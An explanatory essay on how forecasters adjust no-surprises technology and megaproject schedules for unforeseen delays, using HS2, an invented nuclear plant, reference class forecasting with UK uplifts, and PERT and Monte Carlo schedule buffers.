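# Budgeting for unforeseen obstacles in long-range technology forecasts

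## What a no-surprises forecast is and why it tends to run short

A long-range technology forecast gives a date, or a range of dates, for the arrival of a technology or the completion of a large project. Some forecasts come from engineers who add up the steps of a construction plan, others from analysts who run a mathematical model of technical progress. Many are no-surprises forecasts, meaning that their dates or durations hold only if no unexpected obstacle, disaster or deliberate slowdown occurs. Forecasters do not always state this condition. An all-things-considered forecast also accounts for what the plan or model leaves out. Budgeting for unforeseen obstacles means getting from the no-surprises date to the all-things-considered one. Forecasters disagree about how to do this, and some hold that certain forecasts do not need it.

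High Speed Two (HS2), the railway under construction between London and Birmingham, is a current example. In May 2026 the UK Department for Transport announced that trains would start running on the full line between May 2040 and December 2043. According to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026), that is between about three and 13 years later than the department expected in 2020. Officials told MPs that the new range covers normal project risks but leaves out "black swan events", meaning rare and extreme shocks (House of Commons Transport Committee, *HS2 Progress Update*, 2026). Mark Wild, the chief executive of HS2 Ltd, the public body building the line, said that a range wide enough for such events would be too broad to mean anything. So a forecast can allow for many ordinary problems and still be a no-surprises forecast with respect to extreme ones.

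The usual measure of lateness is the schedule overrun, which is the actual duration divided by the estimated duration, minus one. A project planned for ten years that took fourteen had an overrun of 40%.

### What a single date can mean

Suppose a planner could carry out the same project a thousand times and record how long each attempt took. The durations would vary, and the planner could use any of several points in their distribution as the forecast. The best guess, in the sense of the most likely duration, is the one that occurs most often. The median is the duration that half the attempts finish within. Project managers call it P50, the date that the project has a 50% chance of meeting, and P80 is the later date that it has an 80% chance of meeting. The mean is the average of all the durations, and a few disastrous attempts can raise it well above the median.

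In the Australian Department of Finance's *Defining P50 and P80*, a P80 cost estimate is the figure that a project will stay within 80% of the time, not an estimate plus or minus 20%. Its example is an invented project estimated at $1,000, using the most likely value for the risks in each item. That estimate is at about P15, so the project would exceed it about 85% of the time. Choosing a sensible value for every item can therefore produce a total that the project will probably exceed. The same logic applies to dates.

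This is partly because the range around a most likely value is usually lopsided. In another of the department's examples, earthworks will most likely cost $5.0 million but could cost anything from $4.0 million to $7.0 million. If the probability falls in a straight line from the most likely figure to zero at each end of the range, the mean is about $5.3 million, and the job has a two-in-three chance of costing more than $5.0 million.

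A target differs from a forecast because somebody chooses it to influence the result. The UK transport secretary's *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (Alexander, 2026) put the opening of the railway's first stage between May 2036 and October 2039. Wild has set HS2 Ltd an "ambition" of late 2037, in the lower half of that range, to push the company to work more efficiently. Alexander supports the ambition but acknowledged that the company might later report a date beyond it. Late 2037 is therefore a management tool, not a median forecast. The railway's chance of meeting it is not yet known. Wild told the MPs that the ends of the range have no probabilities attached, and that a P50 and a P80 would follow in April 2027.

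A no-surprises forecast doesn't correspond to a fixed percentile. It may fall at P15 or P45, depending on how likely surprises are. It can also be a full probability distribution, but if the forecaster left surprises out of the model, its median is the P50 only for cases where none occur.

### A ten-year plan in five stages

Take an invented first-of-a-kind plant, with a plan of five consecutive stages (design, licensing, site works, construction and testing) of two years each. Every stage has a 20% chance of a surprise that costs two years, and the surprises are independent of one another. Any given stage will probably go to plan. The plant, however, opens after ten years only if all five do, and the chance of that is

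0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The average delay is five stages times 0.2 times two years, which is two years, so the mean duration is twelve years. The whole spread looks like this:

| Surprises | Duration | Chance of exactly this duration | Chance of finishing by then | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 12 years | 41% | 74% | 20% |
| 2 | 14 years | 20% | 94% | 40% |
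| 3 | 16 years | 5% | 99% | 60% |
| 4 or 5 | 18 or 20 years | under 1% | 100% | 80% or 100% |

The ten-year date is therefore a P33. The P50 is twelve years and the P80 is fourteen. Two years is the most likely duration of each stage, so the individual estimates are correct. The error is treating their sum as the most likely total. For the ten-year date to be a P80, the chance of a surprise in each stage would have to fall from 20% to about 4%.

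In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave the example of a building that opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or freak weather. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and they observed that people don't properly account for this when they judge by intuition.

The example makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that delays strike each stage independently. If a single cause, such as a shortage of specialist engineers, delayed either all five stages or none, the plant would have an 80% chance of opening after ten years and a 20% chance of taking twenty. The mean would still be twelve years, but the planners would meet their date far more often and miss it by far more when they did miss. Real projects probably fall somewhere in between. The second assumption is that each stage waits for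 the one before it, so a delay to one stage delays all the later ones by the same amount. This is true of some projects. Wild told the MPs that HS2 Ltd would finish the civil engineering before laying any track, because doing both at once had got Crossrail, the project that built London's Elizabeth line, into trouble. Under that plan, a very wet year would delay all the work that followed.

### Merging paths and lopsided delays

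Most large schedules also have tasks that run in parallel and must all finish before the next one can start. Suppose the plant's testing stage needs both the building and a specially made component, and each has a 50% chance of being ready on time. If the two are independent, there is only a 25% chance that both are ready on time. If one is ready early, testing still has to wait for the other.

Schedulers call this effect merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives a similar example. If two tests are each 60% likely to finish on time, a milestone that depends on both is 36% likely to be on time, and a third such test lowers the figure to 22%. In a real case from the paper, the February 2011 schedule for the third National Security Cutter, a US Coast Guard ship, 57 preceding tasks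 led directly into the vessel's preliminary delivery. If each had been 99% likely to be on time, independently of the rest, that delivery would still have had only a 56% chance of being on time. The shipbuilder's schedule had 3,920 activities left to do, and a programme review two months earlier had identified a single risk.

Delays also tend to be longer than the time saved when work finishes early. A task cannot take less time than the physical work requires, but there is no similar limit on how late it can run. For example, HS2 Ltd carries out its earthworks between March and November, and Wild said the remaining civil engineering needs at least three of those seasons and might need four or five.

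If each stage of the plant instead has a 30% chance of finishing six months early, a 40% chance of finishing on time and a 30% chance of finishing two years late, early and late finishes are equally likely and two years is a fair median for every stage. But the average stage takes 2.45 years, so five stages take 12.25 years on average. A planner who adds up the five unbiased medians gets ten years, which is more than two years too short.

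Some forecasts are extremely lopsided. *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue that Habryka hosted, includes a forecast by Ege Erdil, who was then at the research group Epoch. Erdil gave a median of about 40 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely, with a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. Even if such AI arrived tomorrow, it would be only about 40 years ahead of the median, while the slowest fifth of outcomes are at least 135 years behind. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. In such a forecast, the mean can be more than twice the median.

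### The planner's own part in it

All of this would happen even to an unbiased planner, but real planners are also prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go faster than similar past projects did. Kahneman and Tversky noted it in scientists and writers, who underestimate how long their work will take despite long experience of missed schedules, and cited evidence of a similar bias in engineers' estimates for power station repairs. They wrote that wishful thinking explains some cases, but that the error often appears even where people are penalized for underestimating.

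The planning fallacy is narrower than underestimation in general. *Backward planning*, a paper on predictions of task completion time, defines it as expecting a task to take less time than one knows similar tasks have taken. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated their own completion times but not those of others.

Kahneman and Tversky traced the planning fallacy to the question planners ask. Planners who take the inside view forecast from the steps of the project at hand, while those who take the outside view ask how similar projects turned out. In an example from the forum LessWrong, a person who can do a fifth of a job each day expects to finish in five days, but has finished every earlier job just before its deadline, and this deadline is 30 days away. The inside view gives five days and the outside view about 30. Kahneman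 and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the inside view, which bases predictions on plans and scenarios and neglects past statistics.

Kahneman and Tversky doubted that adding a "slippage factor" to a plan does enough, because the adjusted figure tends to stay too close to the original one. They also acknowledged that some forecasts, such as the date by which researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia, have little or no record to consult. So the outside view is least available for technologies that nobody has built before, where a plan made without it may well be at its weakest.

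The best-known summary of this tendency is Hofstadter's law, the joke in Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that everything takes longer than expected, even for someone who has allowed for Hofstadter's law. Hofstadter had computer chess in mind. People had once expected a machine to become world champion in ten years, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. A machine first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. The law is hard to use in forecasting because it doesn't specify how much time to add and, read literally, implies that no allowance is ever enough.

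### Surprises that nobody has listed

Planners can estimate many of these effects with a schedule risk analysis, one of GAO's *Ten Best Practices* for scheduling, which simulates the plan with uncertain durations and risks. The results show the chance of meeting a completion date and the reserve of time needed to reach a chosen level of confidence. But the planner can enter only risks that somebody has thought of.

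That is the difference between known and unknown unknowns. Rain on the HS2 earthworks is a known unknown, because forecasters can't say which year will be wet but can allow for a wet year in their range. Unknown unknowns are events that the forecaster has not thought of. A clear example is the loss of steel production in Mariupol after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which nobody could have anticipated. Wild said that Mariupol had supplied steel to HS2. Unknown unknowns can also bring a date forward, as an unexpected discovery might, so they are a reason to widen a forecast in both directions. Whether they also justify a later forecast depends on whether unforeseen delays outnumber or outweigh unforeseen accelerations, and the answer may differ between a building site and a laboratory.

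### A missed date and a wrong forecast

The forecast "ten years, if nothing unexpected happens" is wrong only if nothing unexpected happens and the project still takes longer than ten years. If something unexpected happens and the project takes fourteen years, the forecast may still have been right, because its condition was not met. In the example of the invented plant, the conditional forecast is true by construction, while the plain forecast "the plant will open in ten years" is wrong two times in three.

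HS2's rising costs show how one miss can contain both kinds of failure. Alexander attributes about a third of the increase to inflation, which broke a condition of the forecast and which Wild said would have been very difficult to predict in 2020. She attributes the other two thirds to necessary work that the original plan omitted, underestimation and inefficient delivery, all within the control of HS2 Ltd, its suppliers or earlier governments. She also reports that planners underestimated the time for testing the railway by three years. The omitted work and the testing time were planning mistakes that outside events don't explain.

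Forecasters can abuse this distinction by blaming almost any delay on an unstated condition. A condition excuses a missed forecast only if the forecaster named it beforehand, narrowly enough that others can check it. The participants in the 2023 dialogue did something close to this when they proposed to discuss a future with no slowdown in AI progress, and specified that a ban, heavy regulation or a disruptive war would count as a slowdown.

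Anyone who has to act on the date, though, needs a forecast that also accounts for a possible slowdown. The overall chance of meeting the date is the chance of no slowdown times the chance of meeting the date without one, plus the chance of a slowdown times the chance of meeting the date despite it. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of meeting the date without a slowdown, and the forecaster thinks a slowdown is 30% likely and would leave only a 10% chance of meeting the date. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38%. The 30% and the 10% are hard to estimate because the model leaves them out.

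Forecasters propose three ways to address this shortfall. The first is to set aside the plan's own stages and correct the date using the record of comparable projects. The second is to keep the plan or model and add an explicit surprise buffer for problems that nobody has named. The third, used where people have already measured a steady rate of progress, is to extend that trend until it reaches the chosen level and add no extra delay. Supporters of these methods disagree about how large the shortfall usually is, whether it comes from bias, arithmetic or real shocks, and whether surprises only ever cause delay. Recent evidence from AI counts against always adding time. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 after three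 months of new evidence.

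## First view: correct the date with the record of comparable projects

Supporters of the first view think that planners can't list the surprises ahead of them and don't need to. The time that similar completed projects took already includes the delays from every strike, illness and licensing dispute, whether or not anybody foresaw them. Reference class forecasting applies this outside view by collecting comparable completed projects, the reference class, and correcting the new estimate with the distribution of their overruns. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that a forecaster who does this never has to work out how the particular plan might fail.

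### The curriculum project

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes how he stumbled on the idea. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox already knew this when he gave his own estimate, which was much the same as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but by then the education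 ministry had lost much of its enthusiasm for the project.

The delays came from divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with officials, none of which anyone could have predicted from the first two chapters. The other teams had not foreseen their troubles either, but the seven to ten years they took already included the resulting delays. Fox's forecast was therefore far better than the plan's, even though he could not have named the coming problems.

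Kahneman calls the forecast's accuracy a fluke and doesn't treat the result as proof. Fox's survey was one person's memory of a few teams. Kahneman claims that a well-chosen class of comparable projects shows roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the plan's date is nowhere near it. The story also shows how easily people ignore such a warning. The team members had professional expertise in the logic of forecasting, according to the 1993 account quoted in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, and none of them disputed the relevance of Fox's figures, but they stopped discussing them.

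### Moving a guess toward the average

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 procedure keeps some of the forecaster's judgment. The forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates the average and spread of its outcomes, and makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The forecaster then judges how well such estimates predict outcomes. The less predictable the outcome, the further the forecaster moves the intuitive estimate toward the class average.

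Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The publisher believes that, given two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80% of the time. Pure guessing would be right 50% of the time, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, a rough index of predictability that runs from zero to one. The corrected forecast is

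4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

With no predictability, the forecast would be the class average of 4,000. With perfect predictability, it would stay at 12,000.

The class also helps set the width of the forecast. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure would contain the true value, and the value typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. They attribute this partly to experts who assume, without saying so, that conditions will be normal, with no war, depression or sabotage. A no-surprises forecast makes the same assumption. They propose starting from the spread of outcomes in the class and narrowing it only as far as predictability justifies, which is often very little. If forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.4, the range for a single case should still be 92% as wide as the range for the class.

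Kahneman and Tversky suggested forecasting the percentage overrun instead of the cost when projects look too different to compare. A new drug and a new aircraft cost different sums, but their planners may underestimate the cost by similar proportions. Later versions of the method rely on this step. Kahneman and Tversky presented the procedure as a set of suggestions and acknowledged that nobody had evaluated it systematically.

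### Three steps and a Swiss waste store

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, turned these suggestions into a three-step routine for planners, set out in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006). The planner finds a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. In practice, the last step usually means raising the estimate by a percentage, called an uplift, that gives it a chosen chance of not being exceeded.

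Flyvbjerg argues that the method avoids both honest optimism and deliberate understatement by "cutting directly to outcomes". Planners don't have to imagine events or judge their own abilities, so they can't get those things wrong. He expects the greatest benefit for projects that are new to the organisation running them but use familiar technology, such as a city's first tram line.

Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, applied the steps to Switzerland's planned deep stores for radioactive waste. The study was commissioned by the Schweizerische Energie-Stiftung, a foundation that had already called for a larger safety surcharge on the cost estimate. No existing store was an adequate precedent for the Swiss design, so the researchers built a class from the most similar projects. They looked into 87 waste facilities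 and research sites but had data on schedule overruns for only 23 waste stores. They added 177 nuclear power projects and considered 23 underground mines. They had planned to use only first-generation reactors, because the Swiss store would also be a first, but kept all the reactors after finding that their cost overruns had not fallen over time.

They then tested whether the groups could be pooled. The median schedule overrun was 40% for reactors, 41% for high-level waste stores and 40% for stores of less radioactive waste. A Wilcoxon test, which ranks all the overruns together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher, showed no significant difference between the three, so the researchers combined them into a class of 200. The mines had a median schedule overrun of 50%, which was not significantly different, but their cost overruns were. The researchers left the mines out so that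 they could use the same class for both cost and schedule.

The two smaller groups contain only 14 and nine waste stores, so this test could easily miss a real difference. Reactors make up 177 of the 200 projects, so the result essentially describes reactor construction and assumes that waste stores behave the same way. The nearly identical medians support that assumption, but they provide little evidence about the worst delays.

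Budzier and colleagues measured each overrun from the decision to build and sorted them from smallest to largest. If half the projects overran by 40% or less, a planner who wants a 50% chance of finishing on time should add 40% to the schedule. The table applies their uplifts for nuclear projects to the invented ten-year plant from the previous section.

| Chance of finishing by then | Schedule uplift | Duration of the ten-year plan |
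|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 10.2 years |
| 20% | 20% | 12.0 years |
| 50% (P50) | 40% | 14.0 years |
| 80% (P80) | 104% | 20.4 years |
| 90% | 145% | 24.5 years |
| 95% | 163% | 26.3 years |

The stage-by-stage arithmetic gave the same plant a P50 of twelve years, a P80 of fourteen and a maximum of twenty. Based on the record of nuclear projects, the plant has more than a one-in-five chance of exceeding twenty years. On the first view, the planner should use the record because it consists of real overruns, whereas the 20% chance of a surprise in each stage and the limit of one two-year delay per stage were guesses. The uplifts may even be too low for this plant, because its ten years include design and licensing. The reactors' overruns were measured from the decision to build, when much of that work is usually done.

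The straight uplift is also stricter than Kahneman and Tversky's procedure. A planner who submits a ten-year plan is in effect predicting an overrun of zero. If the planner's overrun predictions had a predictability of 0.6, the corrected overrun would be only 16%, and the P50 would be 11.6 years instead of 14. Adding the full 40% amounts to setting predictability at zero. Flyvbjerg allows a lower uplift only if managers have evidence that they estimate significantly better than those in the class did. Few planners keep the records that could show this, so the strict rule is a reasonable default.

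Budzier and colleagues say that the method covers unknown unknowns, because the data include the effects of risks that nobody had identified. Critics reply that nobody can model unknown unknowns in advance, so past overruns can't correct for them. A forecaster can count how often surprises delayed earlier projects without knowing what the next one will be. But the forecaster must also assume that future surprises will be about as frequent and as serious as past ones, which is easier to accept for a tunnel than for a technology in its first decade.

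### Padding that gets counted twice

If estimators already add time for safety, an uplift may count the same risk twice. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) note in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles, that the method has been described as a "contingency on a contingency". Suppose the planner of the invented plant thinks the work will take eight years, adds two for safety and publishes an estimate of ten. A 40% uplift on the published figure gives fourteen years. If the estimates in the reference class contained no padding, the uplift should apply to the eight years, which gives 11.2.

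If the past estimates included contingency, a planner who applies the uplift to an estimate without any will also go wrong, by budgeting too little. Budzier and colleagues could not tell how much contingency the past estimates in their class included. The Swiss operators' own study had proposed a cost contingency of about 23%, which would have covered 28% of past projects if their estimates had contained no contingency, about 17% if they had contained 10%, and only 3% if they had contained about 20%.

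Uplifts also change how people estimate. Cantarelli and colleagues describe the concern that sponsors will submit low figures because they know a reviewer will raise them. A sponsor who wants the official duration to stay at ten years, and expects a 40% uplift, can submit a plan of just over seven years. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that reference class forecasting works best when forecasters want to be accurate. When they understate on purpose, he says, it needs independent review and penalties for misleading forecasts.

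### How the UK government sets uplifts

In 2003 the Treasury concluded that people appraising large public projects were systematically too optimistic, and told them to adjust their estimates with data from past projects. From August 2004 local authorities seeking funding for transport projects had to apply uplifts that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had worked out. Flyvbjerg reports the first use, in October 2004, for a planned second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, making about £320 million. Ove Arup, the engineering firm that reviewed the case, applied the official rail uplifts of 40% and 57% to the base cost. This gave £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. The promoter's total was below even the lower figure. Ove Arup thought its own figures were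 probably low, because the uplifts assume a finished business case and the tram line was at an earlier stage.

The Green Book is the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, and the government revised it in early 2026 after a review (Webster 2026, *The Green Book 2026*). The advice on optimism is in a separate document, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*. It tells appraisers to adjust costs, benefits and durations explicitly, using data from past or similar projects, and then to allow for the project's unique characteristics. It also supplies uplifts for generic types of project, for use only when appraisers have no better data.

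Transport has better data. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects prepared for the UK Department for Transport, draws on 2,522 new rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects, compared with 252 for the 2004 uplifts in these categories. The update covers schedules as well as costs and gives separate uplifts for three approval stages, from the first outline of a business case to the full one.

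It also contains rules that address some of the objections. Appraisers remove contingency from the base estimate before applying uplifts, to avoid counting it twice. The researchers consider a class of fewer than 20 projects too small. The UK data include only 18 rail projects for cost and eight for schedule, so UK rail schemes use international figures. For road costs, the researchers recommend a UK class, because there are 202 UK projects and most of the statistical tests showed a difference from the rest of the world. The uplifts matter most early on. As the design becomes more detailed, the department moves to a risk analysis of the project's own parts. A large gap between the two estimates may mean that the project team has misunderstood its risks.

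The researchers expected uplifts to shrink steadily as planning progressed, but the median did not. For rail costs, the P50 uplift is 19% at all three stages, while the P80 uplift falls from 121% to 77% and then 60%. They suggest that planners anchor on early figures and adjust them only slightly, so more planning makes large overruns less likely but hardly improves the typical estimate.

The revision also showed how much an uplift can depend on its sample. The P50 cost uplift for rail was 40% in 2004, based on 46 projects, and 19% in 2020, based on 355. The P80 barely changed, from 57% to 60%. Planners who used the 2004 P50 to estimate the typical overrun would have added about twice as much as the larger sample supports.

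### Choosing the class

A project belongs to many classes. In Kahneman and Tversky's publishing example, the class could be books by the same author, books on the same topic or all hardcover novels. The widest class gives the best statistics but may be too mixed to be informative about the book. The author's previous books are the natural comparison, but there may be too few of them to include an outcome like the next book's.

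The choice can matter as much as the decision to use the method. The invented plant is a nuclear project in the table above, but somebody could reasonably call it a building, or compare it with other large construction projects. With the schedule uplifts from the 2020 transport update, measured at the full business case, the same ten-year plan gives these dates:

| Reference class | Projects with schedule data | P50 | P80 |
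|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear projects | 200 | 14.0 years | 20.4 years |
| Rail | 133 | 12.0 years | 16.1 years |
| Roads | 340 | 11.1 years | 15.7 years |
| Buildings | 112 | 10.5 years | 16.8 years |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 10.4 years | 14.0 years |
| IT | 1,318 | 10.0 years | 15.8 years |

The P50 ranges from ten to fourteen years depending on the class, so an optimist can remove the whole correction and return to the inside view by picking a favourable one. A forecaster can guard against such a choice by selecting the class before looking at its overruns and by publishing the results for the closest alternatives. The P80 is more robust, since every class gives at least fourteen years.

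Narrowing the class is only a partial remedy. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 52 projects by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, who found that matching projects on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but shrank the classes, which made the results less reliable. Other researchers give more weight to the most similar projects or calculate a similarity score. Cantarelli and colleagues consider these variants promising but find that few people have tested them on real projects.

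Abandoned projects are a different problem because they have no overrun to record. The sites that Budzier and colleagues investigated include Yucca Mountain, the stalled US repository, which has no completion date. In Fox's figures, 40% of teams gave up. If the successful teams were spread evenly between seven and ten years, their median was eight and a half. Counting the teams that gave up, a new team's P50 would be nine and a half years, and it would have no P80, because fewer than 80% of teams finished.

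The same arithmetic applies to the nuclear class. If sponsors had abandoned one project in five, there would be 50 failures alongside the 200 completions, and the invented plant's P50 would rise from fourteen years to about seventeen. Its P80 would match the worst overrun on record, 2,200%, which turns a ten-year plan into 230 years. Uplifts from completed projects therefore estimate how long a project will take if it finishes, and forecasters of new technologies need to add the chance that the work stops.

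### Tests against other methods

Most of the tests that Cantarelli and colleagues review favour reference class forecasting, but many are small, and most concern cost, which is only indirect evidence about dates. In the Swiss study, cost and schedule overruns had a correlation of 0.39, so a method that corrects one won't necessarily correct the other.

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested reference class forecasting on a single construction project. They built four classes for it, from construction projects in general to office finishing works, and compared the forecasts with those from two common alternatives. Monte Carlo simulation runs the plan many times with uncertain inputs, and earned value management projects the final cost from progress so far. Reference class forecasting was more accurate, but only when the projects in the class were similar enough to the one being forecast. One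 project can't show how often the method would be more accurate, although a follow-up by the same researchers on 23 completed projects gave the same ranking.

Results from larger samples are more mixed. Bayram and Al-Jibouri studied 420 public buildings in Turkey and found that uplifts improved the cost forecasts. The method did best before the design stage, while simple regression did better with the detailed estimates available afterwards. Park compared 107 projects and found reference class forecasts in the UK more accurate than Monte Carlo forecasts in the US, but the difference may be due to the countries rather than the methods.

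Fridgeirsson examined 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no urgent need for the road administration to switch methods, because its existing one, based on its own past costs, worked well enough. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest that the forecasts were already fairly accurate. Correcting for bias helps little when forecasts have little bias, and an uplift based on foreign projects could make them worse.

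Other results are less favourable to this method. In data from nine US nuclear power plants, Lordan-Perret and colleagues found that conventional estimates of decommissioning costs could outperform reference class estimates at moderate confidence levels, though the reference class estimates tended to do better at high ones. Themsen followed one large Danish public project and concluded that the method had not improved its cost estimates, because people with a stake in the result still produced them.

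Long forecasts have drawbacks too. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan studied 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects and found that reference class forecasting would have stopped some loss-making dams but also ruled out some that paid off. Overall, the portfolio would have been no better.

The evidence for the method is strongest where projects are numerous and similar, estimates are still rough, and past estimates ran badly short. The evidence is weaker that an uplift should replace the plan's own information. In a simulation study, Bordley combined a reference class with a model's forecast and got smaller errors than with either alone. This approach is closer to Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, which mixes the class with the planner's judgment, than to a fixed uplift.

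### Technologies that nobody has built

Flyvbjerg acknowledges that finding a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond anything in the record. Kahneman and Tversky addressed a similar complaint, that their corrected forecasts would almost never predict an exceptional result. They replied that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but it is less convincing for a forecast about a single technology whose success would be an exception.

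When an industry has no completed projects to compare with, a forecaster can choose the reference class by novelty and complexity instead. Cantarelli and colleagues report this proposal for fusion power plants, which have no completed predecessors and would be compared with other projects that were equally new and complicated. This gives the forecaster a class to use, but it is still hard to judge which projects were equally new.

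A less formal alternative is to ask people to recall similar projects. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, tested this on MBA students with a disguised description of a real European space mission. The students chose one of five bands for the share of the mission's five scientific objectives that it would achieve. Of 53 students who received no guidance, 23% chose correctly, little better than the 20% expected from guessing. Of 45 who first recalled similar projects, 27% did. Eight small groups, whose members pooled and discussed their comparisons, scored 57%. But eight groups is a small sample, they had about two hours and an internet connection, and many of their members had already worked on the same question. The experiment suggests that recalling a few comparisons adds little by itself, though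 it tested forecasts of one mission's success, not its timing.

Even a good reference class can't help if there is no estimate to correct. A 40% uplift can correct the plant's schedule from ten years to fourteen only because somebody could list its stages and put a duration on each. If researchers don't yet know which steps remain, the ten years are a guess, and adding 40% doesn't make the figure more reliable.

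## Second view: leave room for surprises inside the plan

Supporters of the second view keep the plan and add time to it. They estimate how likely each stage is to go wrong and how long the delay would last, and they write a buffer for surprises into the schedule. They don't need a record of comparable projects, so they can use the method for a plant that nobody has built before. Critics can also inspect the result, for example by raising a licensing risk estimate they think is too low and seeing how far the date moves.

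A plan also contains information that other projects can't supply. Suppose the builders of the hypothetical ten-year plant finish design and licensing on time. Three stages remain, each with a 20% chance of a two-year surprise, so the chance of opening on schedule in ten years rises from 33% to 51%. The P50 falls from twelve years to ten, and the P80 from fourteen to twelve. A 40% uplift fixed at the start would not reflect this progress.

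### Contingency and reserve

Project managers often separate contingency, a buffer for named risks such as the late delivery of a specially made component, from reserve, a buffer for problems nobody has named. A planner can calculate contingency from the probability and length of each named delay, but has to judge the size of a reserve or infer it from past delays that named risks didn't account for. The model behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, includes an explicit allowance for unknown problems.

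Organisations use these words differently. NASA, the US space agency, divides its buffers mainly by who controls them. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), each project manager holds some extra time and may use it for known risks or unforeseen events. Headquarters can hold additional time, equal to the difference between the manager's schedule and the later date to which the agency commits.

### From three guesses to a range of dates

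The US Navy developed an early method for sizing a buffer, the program evaluation and review technique (PERT), for its Polaris missiles in the late 1950s. The planner gives each task an optimistic duration *a*, a most likely duration *m* and a pessimistic duration *b*, and then calculates

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6 and standard deviation = (*b* − *a*) / 6.

Suppose each stage of the plant could take 1.5 years at best, two years most likely and four years at worst. The mean is 2.25 years and the standard deviation is 0.42. The means of the five stages add up to 11.25 years. Standard deviations don't add this way, because independent delays partly cancel out, so the planner squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives 0.93 years. If the total follows a bell curve, the P80 is about twelve years, which is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean.

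That is two years less than the plant's P80 of fourteen. PERT treats the pessimistic duration as a rare extreme, but each stage of the plant has a 20% chance of taking four years. Planners who enter a merely bad outcome as the worst case will get dates that are too early. PERT also follows only the longest path through the plan, so it doesn't account for merge bias.

Monte Carlo schedule simulation has neither limitation. *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (Prince, 2019) describes NASA's version. Analysts link all the tasks in a network and give each one a probability distribution of durations, usually a triangle that peaks at the most likely value. They add a list of risks, each with a probability and an effect. The computer draws a random value for every duration and risk, calculates the finish date, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that finish by a given date estimates the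 chance of meeting it.

For the invented plant, the simulation would give the same results as simple multiplication, a P50 of twelve years and a P80 of fourteen. A planner who wants an 80% chance of success should therefore add a four-year buffer. A schedule with thousands of linked tasks is too complicated for multiplication and needs the simulation.

### Why the plan gives an earlier date than the record

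The plan gives earlier dates than those based on the record of nuclear projects, partly because it leaves out some risks and partly because it treats the stages as independent.

The table shows what happens when a planner relaxes these assumptions. In the version with a shared cause, there is a one-in-four chance of a shortage of engineers, which raises the risk of a surprise to 50% in every stage. Without the shortage, the risk is 10%, so the average is still 20%. In other versions, unnamed problems double the average risk to 40%. In the one that also has a shared cause, the risk is equally likely to be 70% in every stage or 10% in every stage.

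| Version of the ten-year plan | Chance of opening in ten years | P50 | P80 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named risks, independent stages | 33% | 12 years | 14 years | 14 years |
| Named risks, shared cause | 45% | 12 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| Named risks, all five stages slip or none does | 80% | 10 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Doubled risk, independent stages | 8% | 14 years | 16 years | 16 years |
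| Doubled risk, shared cause | 30% | 14 years | 18 years | 18 years |
| Record of nuclear projects | at most 10% | 14.0 years | 20.4 years | 24.5 years |

Correlation between stages makes both an on-time finish and a very late one more likely. In the version with a one-in-four chance of a shortage, it raises the chance of taking more than fourteen years from 6% to 13% but doesn't change the P50 or P80. To move the P50, the planner has to add the unnamed risks.

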